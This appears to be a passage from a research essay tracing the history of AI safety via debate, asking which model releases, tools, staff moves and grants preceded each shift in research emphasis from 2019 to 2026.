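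Only model judges could supply verdicts on that scale. Before researchers switched to them, DeepMind had tried to learn more from a small number of human judges. On AXRP, Irving called human data "precious and expensive" and described trying to identify the questions on which a person's answer would teach the system most. The usual method compares the predictions of several copies of a model. Ten partly retrained copies of Chinchilla would have needed about 280 gigabytes for the retrained parts alone. The team tried a less demanding version, but it could not reliably distinguish questions the model had yet to learn about from questions on which people disagree.

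### What came before each change

The table compares the main changes of emphasis with the dates of possible causes.

| Change of emphasis | Came before | Came too late | What the dates suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| From AI debaters to human ones, 2019 | Language models too weak to debate | GPT-3 (2020) | Weak models were probably the main cause |
| OpenAI's researchers stop working on debate, by April 2021 | Obfuscated arguments; GPT-3 | Later grants and training services | Several causes that cannot be told apart |
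| Debates about stories at NYU, 2022 | Bowman's research group | GPT-4 (2023) | Better debating models did not cause the restart |
| Models as debaters and judges, 2023–2024 | GPT-4 and Claude 2 (both 2023) | Tinker (October 2025) | Better models were necessary |
| First trained debaters, 2023–2024 | Claude 2 at Anthropic; Llama 3 for NYU | Tinker | Suitable models were necessary, but earlier results also mattered |
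| Theory and safety cases, 2023–2025 | Irving's posts at DeepMind and UK AISI | The Alignment Project (August 2025) | Staff mattered more than this fund |
| Reinforcement learning on debates, 2026 | Stronger models; Tinker | Resolution's grant (July 2026) | Tools helped small groups, but do not explain Google's work |
| More studies with human judges, 2025–2026 | UK AISI's alignment agenda (May 2025) | Resolution's grant | No single cause stands out |

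The end of OpenAI's debate research is the hardest change to explain. Barnes and Christiano published their account of obfuscated arguments in December 2020, before Amodei founded Anthropic, so his departure did not cause the technical setback. But OpenAI was already recruiting people to align GPT-3, and those who had worked on debate were turning to other methods or leaving. The setback alone was probably not enough to end the research, because Irving knew about it and still had debate as his main agenda at DeepMind in 2022.

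Tinker and similar services cannot have caused the first return to training, because Anthropic had its own model and computers in 2023 and NYU's study came out a year before Tinker. Llama 3 is a more plausible influence on the NYU study, but earlier research also gave the researchers a reason to try training. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* cites promising results from human debates and best-of-N, and notes that earlier training had not significantly improved judges' accuracy. Llama 3 and the earlier research both came before the experiment, so dates alone cannot show which mattered more.

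Irving's career is more closely connected to the theoretical work than to the experiments. He co-wrote the 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate while at DeepMind. Soon after joining UK AISI in 2024, he helped start its safety case team, about a year before the institute published its debate-based safety case. The institute's paper on prover-estimator debate appeared in June 2025, too early for The Alignment Project to have prompted it either. The fund looks more like a result of the new agenda than a cause of it.

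Google DeepMind continued its debate research after Irving left, publishing its large study of model judges seven months later, in July 2024. Jonah Brown-Cohen, the lead author of the 2023 theory paper, also co-wrote the announcement of the company's 2026 training results with Kenton and colleagues. Irving told 80,000 Hours that AI companies do hardly any theory because they have learned from long experience that experiments work. Brown-Cohen's work is an exception that links the theory to the training runs inside one company.

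Google and much smaller groups both ran training studies in 2026, so the cause has to be something they shared. Rented hardware and open-weight models cannot explain Google's decision, because it trained its own Gemini models. Better models and the growing use of model judges as a source of reward affected everyone, and both preceded the studies. Cheaper tools explain why groups outside the large companies could take part.

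The $160 million grant came too late to cause any of these changes. Pirate Wires (2026) reported it on 10 July, in the week of its announcement. In Pfau's list of posts, the training results from Wells and colleagues appear between Resolution's launch in June and that announcement. Arcadia Alignment's post came after the announcement, but experiments of that size take time, so the work had probably started before the grant became public.
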